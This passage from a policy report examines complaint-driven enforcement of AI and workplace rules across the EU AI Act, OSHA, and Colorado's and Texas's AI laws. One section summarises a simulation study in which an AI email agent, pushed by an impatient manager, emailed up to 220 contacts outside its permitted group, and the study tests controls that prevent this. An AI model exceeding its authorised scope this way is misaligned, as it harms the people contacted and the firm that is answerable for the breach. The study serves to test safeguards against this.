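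Oversight also depends on whether anyone reports a problem. Anyone may complain to the authority, and employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system. But detecting a biased ranking requires comparing many applicants, which no single applicant can do. Providers must report serious incidents, including violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, but they can report discrimination only if they have looked for it. A national equality body may be better placed, because it can collect complaints about the same product from applicants to several employers and then obtain the provider's documentation through the market authority.

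### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for large language models and other general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers may skip the first two steps for most models released openly under a free licence. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for SMEs to comply, but the simplified form in Article 11 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus created no equivalent for models.

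Small companies get no relief if they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Some American laws add a revenue test, but the EU does not. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computation, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

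The well-funded laboratory in the first section used exactly 10^25 FLOP, so any larger training run would bring it under the presumption. The limit on its fines would also rise sharply. If it broke a duty for high-risk systems, the SME rule would limit the fine to 3% of its revenue of 200,000 euros, or 6,000 euros. Fines for providers of general-purpose models come under a separate article, which sets the limit at 15 million euros or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, and has no exception for SMEs. A threshold based on computation is closer to Bradford's advice to measure whatever makes a rule's benefit grow, if computation is a fair proxy for the harm a model could do.

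### Cost estimates and the dispute over relief

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the Act took its final form, and come from parties with an interest in the debate. The Commission, which proposed the law, estimated that compliance would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. Researchers and consultants working for the Commission separately estimated that a new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros for a company without one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, concluded that an SME with a high-risk system could face costs of up to 400,000 euros.

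Most of the gap comes from the quality management system. At these prices, setting one up would cost the CV company between 13% and 22% of a year's revenue. If the Commission's guidelines cut that cost substantially, Article 63 may save the company more than the simplified form does.

Critics argue that the relief is too small because a shorter form does not reduce the cost of a bias test, which is largely fixed. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of the complaint, writing that delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. They also relaxed the duty to teach staff about AI, citing data that it particularly burdened smaller companies. But industry pressed hardest for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, many of them large, asked for a two-year pause, and they got a sixteen-month delay for the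 listed uses.

Critics argue that an applicant has the same rights whatever the size of the software company. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the changes that November, together with a separate proposal on data law, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the package as a rollback of rights. For small companies, the criticism seems weaker against the final text's simplified form, which leaves their duties intact. The later dates, the exemption for systems already on the market and the reduced registration requirements all weaken protection, and they benefit companies of every size.

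Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regulation and innovation are compatible, and that legal certainty and public trust are a commercial advantage. Two of the four worked for Adevinta, an online marketplace group, and industry does not usually take this position. Their evidence is largely historical. In the United States and Canada, for example, the chance of a fatal crash on a given flight was 1 in 25,000 in 1959 and has since fallen more than a thousandfold under stricter regulation. Aircraft also improved for other reasons over those decades, and the comparison does not show what a company with 12 employees can afford.

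### An AI agent in a simulated asset manager

Some controls on an AI system may cost a small firm much less than the paperwork does. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security department and a compliance consultant who came two days a month. An AI agent, a language model that could search the firm's contacts and send emails by itself, had to send clients their quarterly results. It was supposed to email only existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main test, 14 of the 415 contacts met all three conditions. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never gave the agent permission to break a rule.

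When the agent's instructions mentioned only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it wrote to people outside the permitted group in 13 of 15 runs. With one sentence stating the three conditions, this fell to 4 of 15. The abstract gives 2, which matches the runs with only three messages. Voroshilov then combined four controls: the stated purpose, a search tool that returned only permitted contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four in place, the agent wrote to no one outside the permitted group in 15 runs, and it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them.

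The paper describes each control as sufficient by itself, which goes beyond its results. The log did not change the agent's behaviour, and the four breaches still occurred when the stated purpose was the only control. The check before each email stopped every breach without the stated purpose or the restricted search, but in two of those runs the agent wrote to nobody.

In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. The abstract reports that 94% of them had not demonstrably consented to marketing, but the paper's own count is 131, or 60%. The 94% figure is roughly the share who were outside the permitted group for any reason. In Hong Kong, sending marketing without consent can bring up to three years in prison. Because each email was accurate and properly written, a compliance officer could not have found the breach by reading them all, only by comparing the recipients with the firm's records.

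Voroshilov calls the experiment an existence proof. It covers one invented firm, one task and synthetic data, and he wrote the manager's messages and scored the breaches alone. Nearly all runs used a single model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two runs on OpenAI's older GPT-4o showed the same failure, but he did not test the four controls on a second model. He developed the controls and sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong. He claims the controls roughly halve operating costs, but he bases this on the number of steps the agent takes and leaves out the staff time needed to set up the controls.

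The vague instruction in the experiment came from the firm using the agent (the "deployer" under the AI Act). An employer could set up CV-screening software just as carelessly, and this would not show in the provider's technical documentation, whatever its length.

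## Complaints and inspections in American workplaces

American labour agencies rely heavily on complaints, a form of what McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarm" oversight. Most violations never reach an agency, and some of the workers in the most dangerous jobs complain the least. This is despite the fact that complaints ought to work well in workplaces, where workers are present every day, often know about the problem, and know who employs them.

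The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, enforces safety rules for most private employers, though some states run their own programmes with its approval. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (2026) cites a count by the union federation AFL-CIO of 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. Federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each of its workplaces once, so the yearly chance of a visit, p in the deterrence formula, is about 0.5%. The chance was higher a few years ago, when there were more inspectors. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports 846 in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025.

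Complaints led to 19% of OSHA's inspections between 2006 and 2016, according to Grittner and Johnson's *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020). In 2004, complaints led to 78% of inspections by the Wage and Hour Division, another Labor Department agency, which enforces the minimum wage and overtime pay.

### A visit or a letter

OSHA responds to a complaint either by inspecting the workplace or by asking the employer to explain itself. The strongest kind of complaint is a formal one, which a current employee or a representative of employees puts in writing and signs. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells officials that an inspection is normally warranted if at least one of several conditions holds, among them:

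- a formal complaint describes the problem in reasonable detail, and there are grounds to believe it;
- the information, whoever sent it, alleges an imminent danger or a violation that could cause serious harm;
- the workplace and the hazard fall under one of OSHA's special campaigns;
- the employer has a recent record of wilful or repeated violations;
- the employer did not properly answer an earlier letter.

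OSHA inspectors normally start an inspection within five working days of a formal complaint about a serious hazard. OSHA ranks complaints below imminent dangers and accidents that kill someone or put three or more workers in the hospital, but above planned inspections.

If no condition holds, OSHA opens an inquiry. An official telephones the employer, describes the alleged hazard and confirms it in a letter. The employer normally has five working days to investigate and report what it found and corrected, preferably with photographs or measurements. OSHA also asks the employer to post the letter where all employees can read it. The person who complained learns what the employer answered, and a current employee who disagrees can sign a written objection, which makes the complaint formal. If the answer is adequate and nobody objects, OSHA usually does not visit.

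The employer's answer is a kind of simplified filing, but unlike a charity's application, it is read by someone who works in the building and can contradict it. OSHA does not always consult that worker. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) reviewed 76 complaint cases and found that OSHA had interviewed the complainant in only 38. In 11 of 30 cases that met the criteria for an inspection, the files contained no clear reason why OSHA had not inspected.

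Oversight of the smallest employers depends even more on complaints. Congress attaches a condition to OSHA's yearly budget that bars planned safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with low injury rates. Under the manual, officials can act on a complaint about an exempt employer only if it comes from a current employee, or from a representative who acts with the employee's knowledge. OSHA seems to have trouble following these limits. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) mentions nearly 500 inspections that may have been barred, apparently under the budget condition.

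### How many violations lie behind a complaint

In *Why Complain?* (2005), the economist David Weil and Amanda Pyles asked whether complaints come from the industries with the most violations. They compared the number of complaints per worker in each industry with an estimate of how common violations were. For overtime pay, the estimates drew on the Current Population Survey, in which the government interviews households about their work. If workers complained wherever employers broke the law, industries with more violations would also have more complaints per worker.

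*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* reports that underlying compliance explained a relatively small part of the differences in complaints between industries, under both wage law and safety law. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil (2010) estimates that there are about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, and describes this estimate as conservative. It covers only overtime, so it does not show how many safety hazards go unreported.

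Weil notes that the ratio of 130 to 1 varies enormously between industries, which makes complaints an unreliable guide to where an agency should look. An agency that follows them will spend too much time on industries whose workers complain readily about few violations, and too little on those whose workers put up with many. He attributes workers' silence to their immigration status, ignorance of their rights and fear of losing their jobs. His list of industries that deserve more attention includes fast food, hotels, cleaning, landscaping and home health care.

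Newer studies also find that few affected workers report violations to the government. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food service workers, and 38% reported violations of labour standards. Of those affected, 26.5% complained to somebody, mostly to management, and 1.4% told a state or federal agency. Researchers at Rutgers University estimated that each year from 2010 to 2020, Oregon employers paid between 88,000 and 128,000 workers less than the minimum wage. The state received an average of 443 wage claims a year, or one for every 200 to 290 underpaid workers.

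### Immigration enforcement and silence

None of these comparisons shows why workers stay silent. Grittner and Johnson came closer to an explanation by studying a change that made contact with the government more frightening for some workers than for others. The federal government introduced the Secure Communities programme county by county from 2008 to 2013. Under it, local police shared arrested people's fingerprints with the immigration authorities. OSHA had no part in the programme, but many Hispanic workers, including citizens, had relatives or friends whom the government could deport.

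The two economists looked at agriculture, construction and manufacturing. They compared how complaints changed after a county joined the programme in industries with many Hispanic workers and in industries with few. They estimate that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. By the same comparison, injuries rose by at least 16% and inspectors found more safety violations, which suggests that employers took less care once workers were less likely to complain.

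The data behind these percentages are coarse. Grittner and Johnson had no figures for individual workplaces, so they used the Hispanic share of workers in each industry in each county. They also counted only complaints and injuries that led to an inspection. Still, both effects disappeared where workers had a union. This supports fear as the explanation, since a union can protect workers who complain.

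The study shows that complaints can lead inspectors away from workplaces with more injuries. Across all workplaces, complaints were more frequent where injuries had been more frequent the year before. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries increased and complaints fell.

### Five conditions for a useful complaint

A violation leads to a useful complaint only if somebody sees the harm, knows its source, knows whom to tell, expects the complaint to have an effect and is not too afraid of reprisal.

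Workers usually meet the first two conditions. They can see an unguarded saw or count their unpaid hours, but they cannot easily detect a hazard that harms them slowly, such as asbestos dust. An inspection prompted by a different complaint may miss the dust, because OSHA generally limits the inspection to the hazards in the complaint and any others in plain sight. Workers also know where they work, but not always which company is responsible. Weil describes hotels in which the owner, the brand, the management company and the agency that supplies the cleaners are all different firms.

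Fewer workers know whom to tell. Most of the surveyed workers who complained went to their managers, who in some cases were presumably the people breaking the law. Whether workers expect a result is harder to measure, but a complainant whom OSHA never interviews has little reason to try again. An earlier paper by Weil describes a further obstacle. If a complaint gets the ventilation repaired, everyone in the workshop benefits, but the person who complained bears the risk alone, so each worker may sensibly wait for somebody else to complain.

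Fear of reprisal is the best-supported explanation for why workers don't report unsafe conditions. More than 22% of American workers say it would stop them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024). Retaliation is illegal, and OSHA withholds a complainant's name on request, but Grittner and Johnson describe the legal protection as almost worthless in practice.

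If only some workers meet each of several conditions for reporting, almost none may meet them all. Suppose every worker meets the first two conditions, a quarter meet each of the other three, and these are independent. Then 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, would report a violation, close to the 1.4% in the survey. For complaints about AI systems, workers may not meet the first two conditions either.

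Small firms also have fewer people who could complain. If each affected worker had a 1.4% chance of going to an agency, independently of the others, a violation affecting 100 workers would produce at least one complaint about 76% of the time. A violation affecting five workers would do so about 7% of the time. Assuming independence is a simplification, since workers in a large firm may each wait for someone else to complain. But withholding a complainant's name also offers less protection in a small firm, where the owner can often guess who complained.

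### Inspections at random in California

If complaints miss so much, it matters whether inspections made without a complaint help. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is misleading, because inspectors usually go where there have been problems. Injuries may also fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody inspects. California's state safety agency avoided both sources of error by choosing some workplaces to inspect at random.

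*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but the agency had not picked. All belonged to single-plant firms, so a company could not move dangerous work to another site (Harvard's summary of the study, 2012). The study then tracked changes in injuries and business results in both groups.

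Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that they estimated savings of about $6 billion if the government extended such inspections across the country. That estimate depends on other workplaces responding as the Californian ones did.

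The finding on survival is reassuring but weaker than the one on injuries. Few firms close each year, so a comparison of 409 pairs could miss a small increase in closures. The researchers wanted further work on which sizes of business benefit most. The study may also understate what inspections achieve, because it does not count firms that became more careful after hearing about a neighbour's inspection.

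### Choosing workplaces from injury records

Choosing workplaces at random sends inspectors to many safe ones. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme instead used injury records to find workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. OSHA assigned some of these inspections at random, which gave the same three economists a second experiment.

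Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction. They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and it is easier because the agency only has to predict injuries, not how each employer will respond to a visit. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they urged OSHA to adopt such methods.

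Inspecting a small firm would probably prevent far fewer injuries. If the 2.4 injuries prevented were 9% of the total, a workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. A workshop with ten employees might have one. If an inspection also reduced injuries there by 9%, OSHA would have to visit about 27 such workshops to prevent as many injuries as one visit did in the programme. An agency that maximises injuries prevented per visit will therefore mostly inspect large workplaces.

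The method also depends on injury records that employers supply. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* objects that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully, and misses firms that report inaccurately or have dangerous conditions that have not yet seriously hurt anyone. More elaborate statistics may help OSHA avoid compliant firms, but they cannot draw on injuries that employers never recorded. Occupational Health & Safety reports that the Labor Department's inspector general has also found that some employers' injury data are missing altogether.

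### The information in a complaint

Workers know about hazards that do not appear in injury records. If a supervisor removes a machine guard, no record will show it until someone is hurt, but the machine's operator can report it the next day. To find the missing guard without a report, OSHA would need an inspector on site, and it cannot send one to most workplaces even once a century.

Workers' complaints also often give inspectors good information. *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, a 2004 report by congressional auditors, found that half the worksites OSHA inspected after complaints had serious violations, those with a substantial probability of causing injury or death. This figure would be more persuasive next to the rate for inspections chosen at random, and OSHA had already screened out the weaker complaints. The Secure Communities study is probably better evidence. If injuries rose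 because workers had stopped complaining, then their complaints, or the threat of them, had been preventing injuries.

Weil would give a fuller investigation to a complaint from an industry where violations are common and workers rarely speak up, since it probably represents many problems that go unreported. The Wage and Hour Division investigated about 340 complaints a year from hotels and motels, and treated each as a separate case. Weil proposed recording the owner, brand and management company every time, so that investigators could see when complaints from different towns involved the same business. The legal scholar Daiquiri Steele goes further, in a proposal described in The Regulatory Review, and would base enforcement mainly on regular checks instead of complaints. These checks would reach workplaces where nobody complains, but they would require far more inspectors than OSHA has.

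A cheaper remedy is to let someone other than the worker take the risk of complaining. In the 2026 survey, Weil and colleagues found that workers with a union were eight times as likely to complain to the government, though unionised workplaces may differ in other ways. Few very small firms have a union. OSHA also accepts complaints from lawyers, clergy, social workers, spouses and nonprofit groups acting for an employee, and it can visit even an exempt employer with five workers in response to such a complaint.

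## Colorado and Texas: enforcing AI law from complaints

In Colorado and Texas, the attorney general enforces the state's AI law and depends largely on complaints. Colorado requires employers and other users of AI to give people much of the information they would need to file a complaint, but it has set aside no money to investigate complaints. In Texas, a single complaint allows the attorney general to demand a good deal of information from a company, but job applicants may never learn that software played a part in rejecting them.

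### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, never took effect. It was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and publish a statement about the systems they used. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from these duties if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment. It would still have had to notify the people affected.

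Small developers had no such exemption. According to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), an earlier version of the bill, they had to give deployers the documentation for an impact assessment, publish a summary of their systems and of how they managed the risk of discrimination, and make disclosures to the attorney general.

The legislature first postponed this law to June 2026 and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. Sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

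The new Act covers automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

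Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the Act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover only businesses that have yearly revenue above roughly $28 million, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A start-up with 15 employees could easily fall below all three limits in California and still have the full set of duties in Colorado.

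Losing the 2024 exemption burdens small employers less than it may seem, because the new Act requires no one to run a risk programme or complete an impact assessment. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for use and human review. It must also tell them about significant updates and keep records for three years. A 12-person company could probably write most of this documentation in a few days.

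Unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the Act does not require the developer to test for bias. The developer has to disclose only known limitations, so one that has never tested its software has little to disclose. The developer also does not have to register with the attorney general or file reports, so the office starts without a list of the companies in the market. Under the state's new chatbot law, however, operators must send the office an annual report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

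### Sixty days to correct a violation

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000. If the attorney general thinks a company can still correct the violation, the office must send a notice and give the company 60 days to do so before suing. This cure period does not apply if the office can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

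The cure period changes the deterrence formula from the first section. The fine F is zero for a company that breaks the law out of ignorance and corrects the mistake in time, so it loses nothing by having failed to read the law. A company that reads the law and decides to wait for a notice from the attorney general before complying is violating it knowingly and could face penalties at once, but the attorney general would have to prove what the company knew. An employer that knowingly failed to send notices to 400 rejected applicants could owe up to $8 million if each missing notice counts as a separate violation.

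Sixty days is enough time to write a missing explanation or correct a web page. A correction made that late helps a rejected applicant much less, since the employer may have filled the job by then.

The cure period expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought, how many cure periods it has offered and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. These figures would show how often a notice is enough to get a violation corrected. However, the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it, so the Act requires only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

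The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, but applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing Colorado law. The court must then divide responsibility between the employer and the developer according to their fault. A company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other party. This especially protects small developers, because a large customer might otherwise make them pay for discrimination by its own managers.

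### What $46,190 pays for

The legislature gave the state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, $46,190 for the Act in the 2026–27 budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. The first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post. McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*, attributes the cut to lower workload estimates that the department provided after the first estimate was published.

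According to *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), this money pays part of an assistant attorney general's salary for consulting interested parties and writing the rules that the Act requires by January 2027. None of it is for handling complaints. The general budget adds $10,096 for insurance, retirement contributions and overheads. Neither the money nor the post continues into 2027–28, the first full budget year in which the Act applies.

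Existing staff will review complaints about AI alongside other complaints about deceptive trade practices and decide which to investigate. Armstrong and Vivek expect only a minimal increase in this work and do not estimate the hours it will take. They also assume that developers and deployers will obey the law and that the courts will see few new cases.

Their estimate may be right if few people complain. But the Act requires employers, landlords and lenders to tell people when software contributed to a rejection and what they can do about it, which ought to produce more complaints. Suppose companies send 200,000 such letters a year and one recipient in 500 complains. The department would receive 400 complaints. Spending two hours on each would take 800 hours, about what 0.4 of a post provides in a year, before any full investigation. Receiving only a handful of complaints would not prove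 that companies are complying, since American workplaces have more violations than complaints.

The office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, as quoted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding and does not define "egregious" or "intentional." It wanted at least a year's delay, a grace period or staged deadlines. A binding rule would certainly be easier for a small company with no lawyer to plan around, but an office with no new investigators probably has to concentrate on the worst cases.

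### The final rules and the xAI lawsuit

The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They become final 20 days after publication.

Much of the argument over the drafts was about when software influences a decision that a person formally makes. Under the October draft, if a manager saw a tool's output and the decision matched it, the office would presume that the tool had influenced the decision. The employer could rebut this, for example by showing that the manager had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful manager will often agree with an accurate tool. But the employer holds almost all the evidence about what the manager relied on, so without a presumption it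 could simply assert that the manager had ignored the tool's output.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes how the adopted rules could apply to an ordinary case in which software ranks several hundred job applications and a manager mostly interviews people near the top. The ranking may have materially influenced the result even though the manager made every decision.

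A rejected person can ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the rules, relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. A small employer with only one personnel manager can therefore get some of the relief that the old exemption gave automatically, but it has to justify refusing a review.

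A lawsuit could still delay enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the attorney general over the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the office from enforcing that law or any law amending it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, until about 17 December 2026, to ask the court to block the new Act. The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The Act's duties start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later or not at all.

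### A rejected applicant in Denver

Suppose a bookkeeper in Denver applies for a job at a 40-employee company that ranks applicants using a small start-up's software. Before the software ranks her, the company must tell her that it uses such a tool and how to find out more. A prominent link on the application page is enough.

If the company rejects her and the ranking influenced its decision, it must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what role the software played. The August draft of the rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives examples of how specific the reasons should be. The company could name her credit score and length of employment, but citing only "internal standards" would not be enough. If the software had inferred her social status from her job history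 and address, the explanation would have to include the inference and the data behind it. The October draft kept these requirements, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), and would also have required the company to identify any factor that automatically disqualified her.

Her letter might explain that the software scored her 41 out of 100, that the score counted for half of the decision, and that the main reasons were a two-year gap in her employment and a prediction that she would soon leave. On request, she can learn the software's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. She can correct the dates if she never had a two-year gap. She has no right to correct the score or the prediction, but she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

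Her complaint could include the letter, her correspondence with the company and proof of the correct dates. An official could quickly see whether a reason was too vague, the letter came late or the company had ignored her correction. The official would need little technical knowledge and no access to the software, so such a case suits an office with few staff.

A regulator that works from letters and complaints will find companies that send poor notices more easily than companies that send none. If an employer sends no notice, the bookkeeper may not suspect that software was involved, and she has no document to attach to a complaint. The employer may not know either, since Barnes & Thornburg warns that recruiters may use public chatbots on their own initiative to screen applicants.

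### Bias that one rejection cannot reveal

Even a perfect letter cannot show the bookkeeper whether the software discriminates against women. If it shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, it rejects 76 of every 100 women who apply, compared with 70 at the men's rate. Six of the 76, or about 8%, were rejected because of the bias, but none of the 76 can tell whether she is one of the six. The harm is local but hard to observe, because it is visible only when the two groups' rates are compared.

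Detecting that difference takes a surprisingly large number of applicants. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For rates of 30% and 24%, n is about 855, so the test needs about 1,710 men and women. An employer that gets 40 applicants for each opening, half of them women, would have to fill 43 jobs to collect enough data. A company with 40 employees might take ten years to do that.

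The start-up could make this comparison much sooner. If it had 100 customers of this size, each filling one job, it would have 4,000 applications to compare, provided the customers shared their data and it knew the applicants' sex. Colorado's Act does not require anyone to make the comparison.

Notices help meet some of the five conditions for a useful complaint, mainly by helping people learn the source of the harm and whom to tell. Because applicants can learn who developed the software, the attorney general could group complaints about different employers by developer, much as Weil suggested grouping complaints about hotels by brand. Twenty complaints about twenty employers that use the same product would be a reason to examine that product.

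Those complaints would still come only from people who were rejected. An investigator also needs the results of successful applicants to find a difference in rates. The Act requires employers to keep, for three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance, but its examples are software versions and change logs, not the scores of everyone who applied. An investigator with access to the software could avoid this problem by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnic origin. The Inspector General tested the IRS similarly, using invented charities. Testing the software this way would not require a complaint, but someone at the department would need the time and skill to do it.

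### Texas: a thin complaint and a broad demand

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It relies mostly on prohibitions and has no general exemption for small companies. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The Act also bans systems intended to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime, and systems built solely to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

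The attorney general must provide a web page where consumers can submit complaints. After a single complaint, the office can send the company a civil investigative demand, a formal request for information that does not require a lawsuit. It can ask for:

- the system's purpose, intended use and the setting in which the company deploys it;
- the types of data used for training and the categories of data it receives as inputs;
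- a description of its outputs;
- the measures by which the company evaluates its performance;
- its known limitations, and how the company monitors it and protects users.

These items resemble the contents of the EU's technical documentation, but the Texas Act does not require a company to prepare such a file in advance. A company that receives a demand might have to assemble one in a hurry, which could be a heavy burden for a small firm if the complaint proved baseless. But most firms would never receive a demand and would have no paperwork.

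As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the prohibitions, and a company has 60 days after a notice to cure a violation. It must then confirm in writing that it has done so, with supporting documents. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation left uncorrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing can have a defence, which reduces the legal risk of testing.

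If the bookkeeper applied for the same job in Dallas, the employer would not have to tell her about the software, because the Act's disclosure duties concern public agencies and health care. She might become suspicious if a rejection arrived at two in the morning, nine minutes after she applied. Her complaint could then contain the job advertisement, her CV and the times of two emails. It would offer far less evidence than the complaint from Denver, but it could be enough for the attorney general to send a demand.

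The larger obstacle is proving intent. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. An email in which a manager asks the developer to keep women off the shortlist would be good evidence, but the difference between 30% and 24% in the example would not be if nobody had wanted it. Federal employment law can cover unintended discrimination, but generally only by employers with at least 15 employees.

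The two states' methods would work better together. Colorado's letter would help the applicant recognise that she had something to report, and a demand like the one in Texas would give the investigator the developer's performance data. Neither would help much in detecting bias that the developer had never measured, unless the law also required a test or the regulator ran one.

### Nudify apps: visible harm and distant operators

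Makers of "nudify" apps cause harm that victims can recognize without statistics. The apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image, and many victims are schoolgirls whose classmates made the pictures. A girl who finds such an image may not know which app produced it, but an investigator can often learn what an app does from its advertising.

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular nudify websites. His office reported that the sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. California's unfair competition law lets the City Attorney sue on behalf of the public, so no victim had to bring the case or give her name.

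By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California, according to Chiu's office. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. This was a considerable result for a single city office in ten months, but its reach was limited. A site that blocks visitors from California can still produce images for users elsewhere, including images of Californians, and an operator can reopen under a new name.

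Finding the operators was part of the difficulty. Some were companies abroad, in countries including Britain and Estonia, and the city began the case without knowing the names of others. A California court can order a foreign operator to stop and to pay, but collecting the money may require help from a court in the operator's country. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detecting these sites is close to 100% because they advertise, but the fine a hidden operator expects to pay may be close to zero.

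The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must identify the image and its location, briefly state that the victim did not consent, and include her signature and contact details. She does not have to find out who made the image or which app they used.

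The platform receives the complaint and can end part of the harm itself, so the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, needs to act only if the platform fails to comply. This saves public investigators a lot of work, at least for images on platforms with a business in the United States, but it does little about copies in private messages or on foreign sites that ignore American law.

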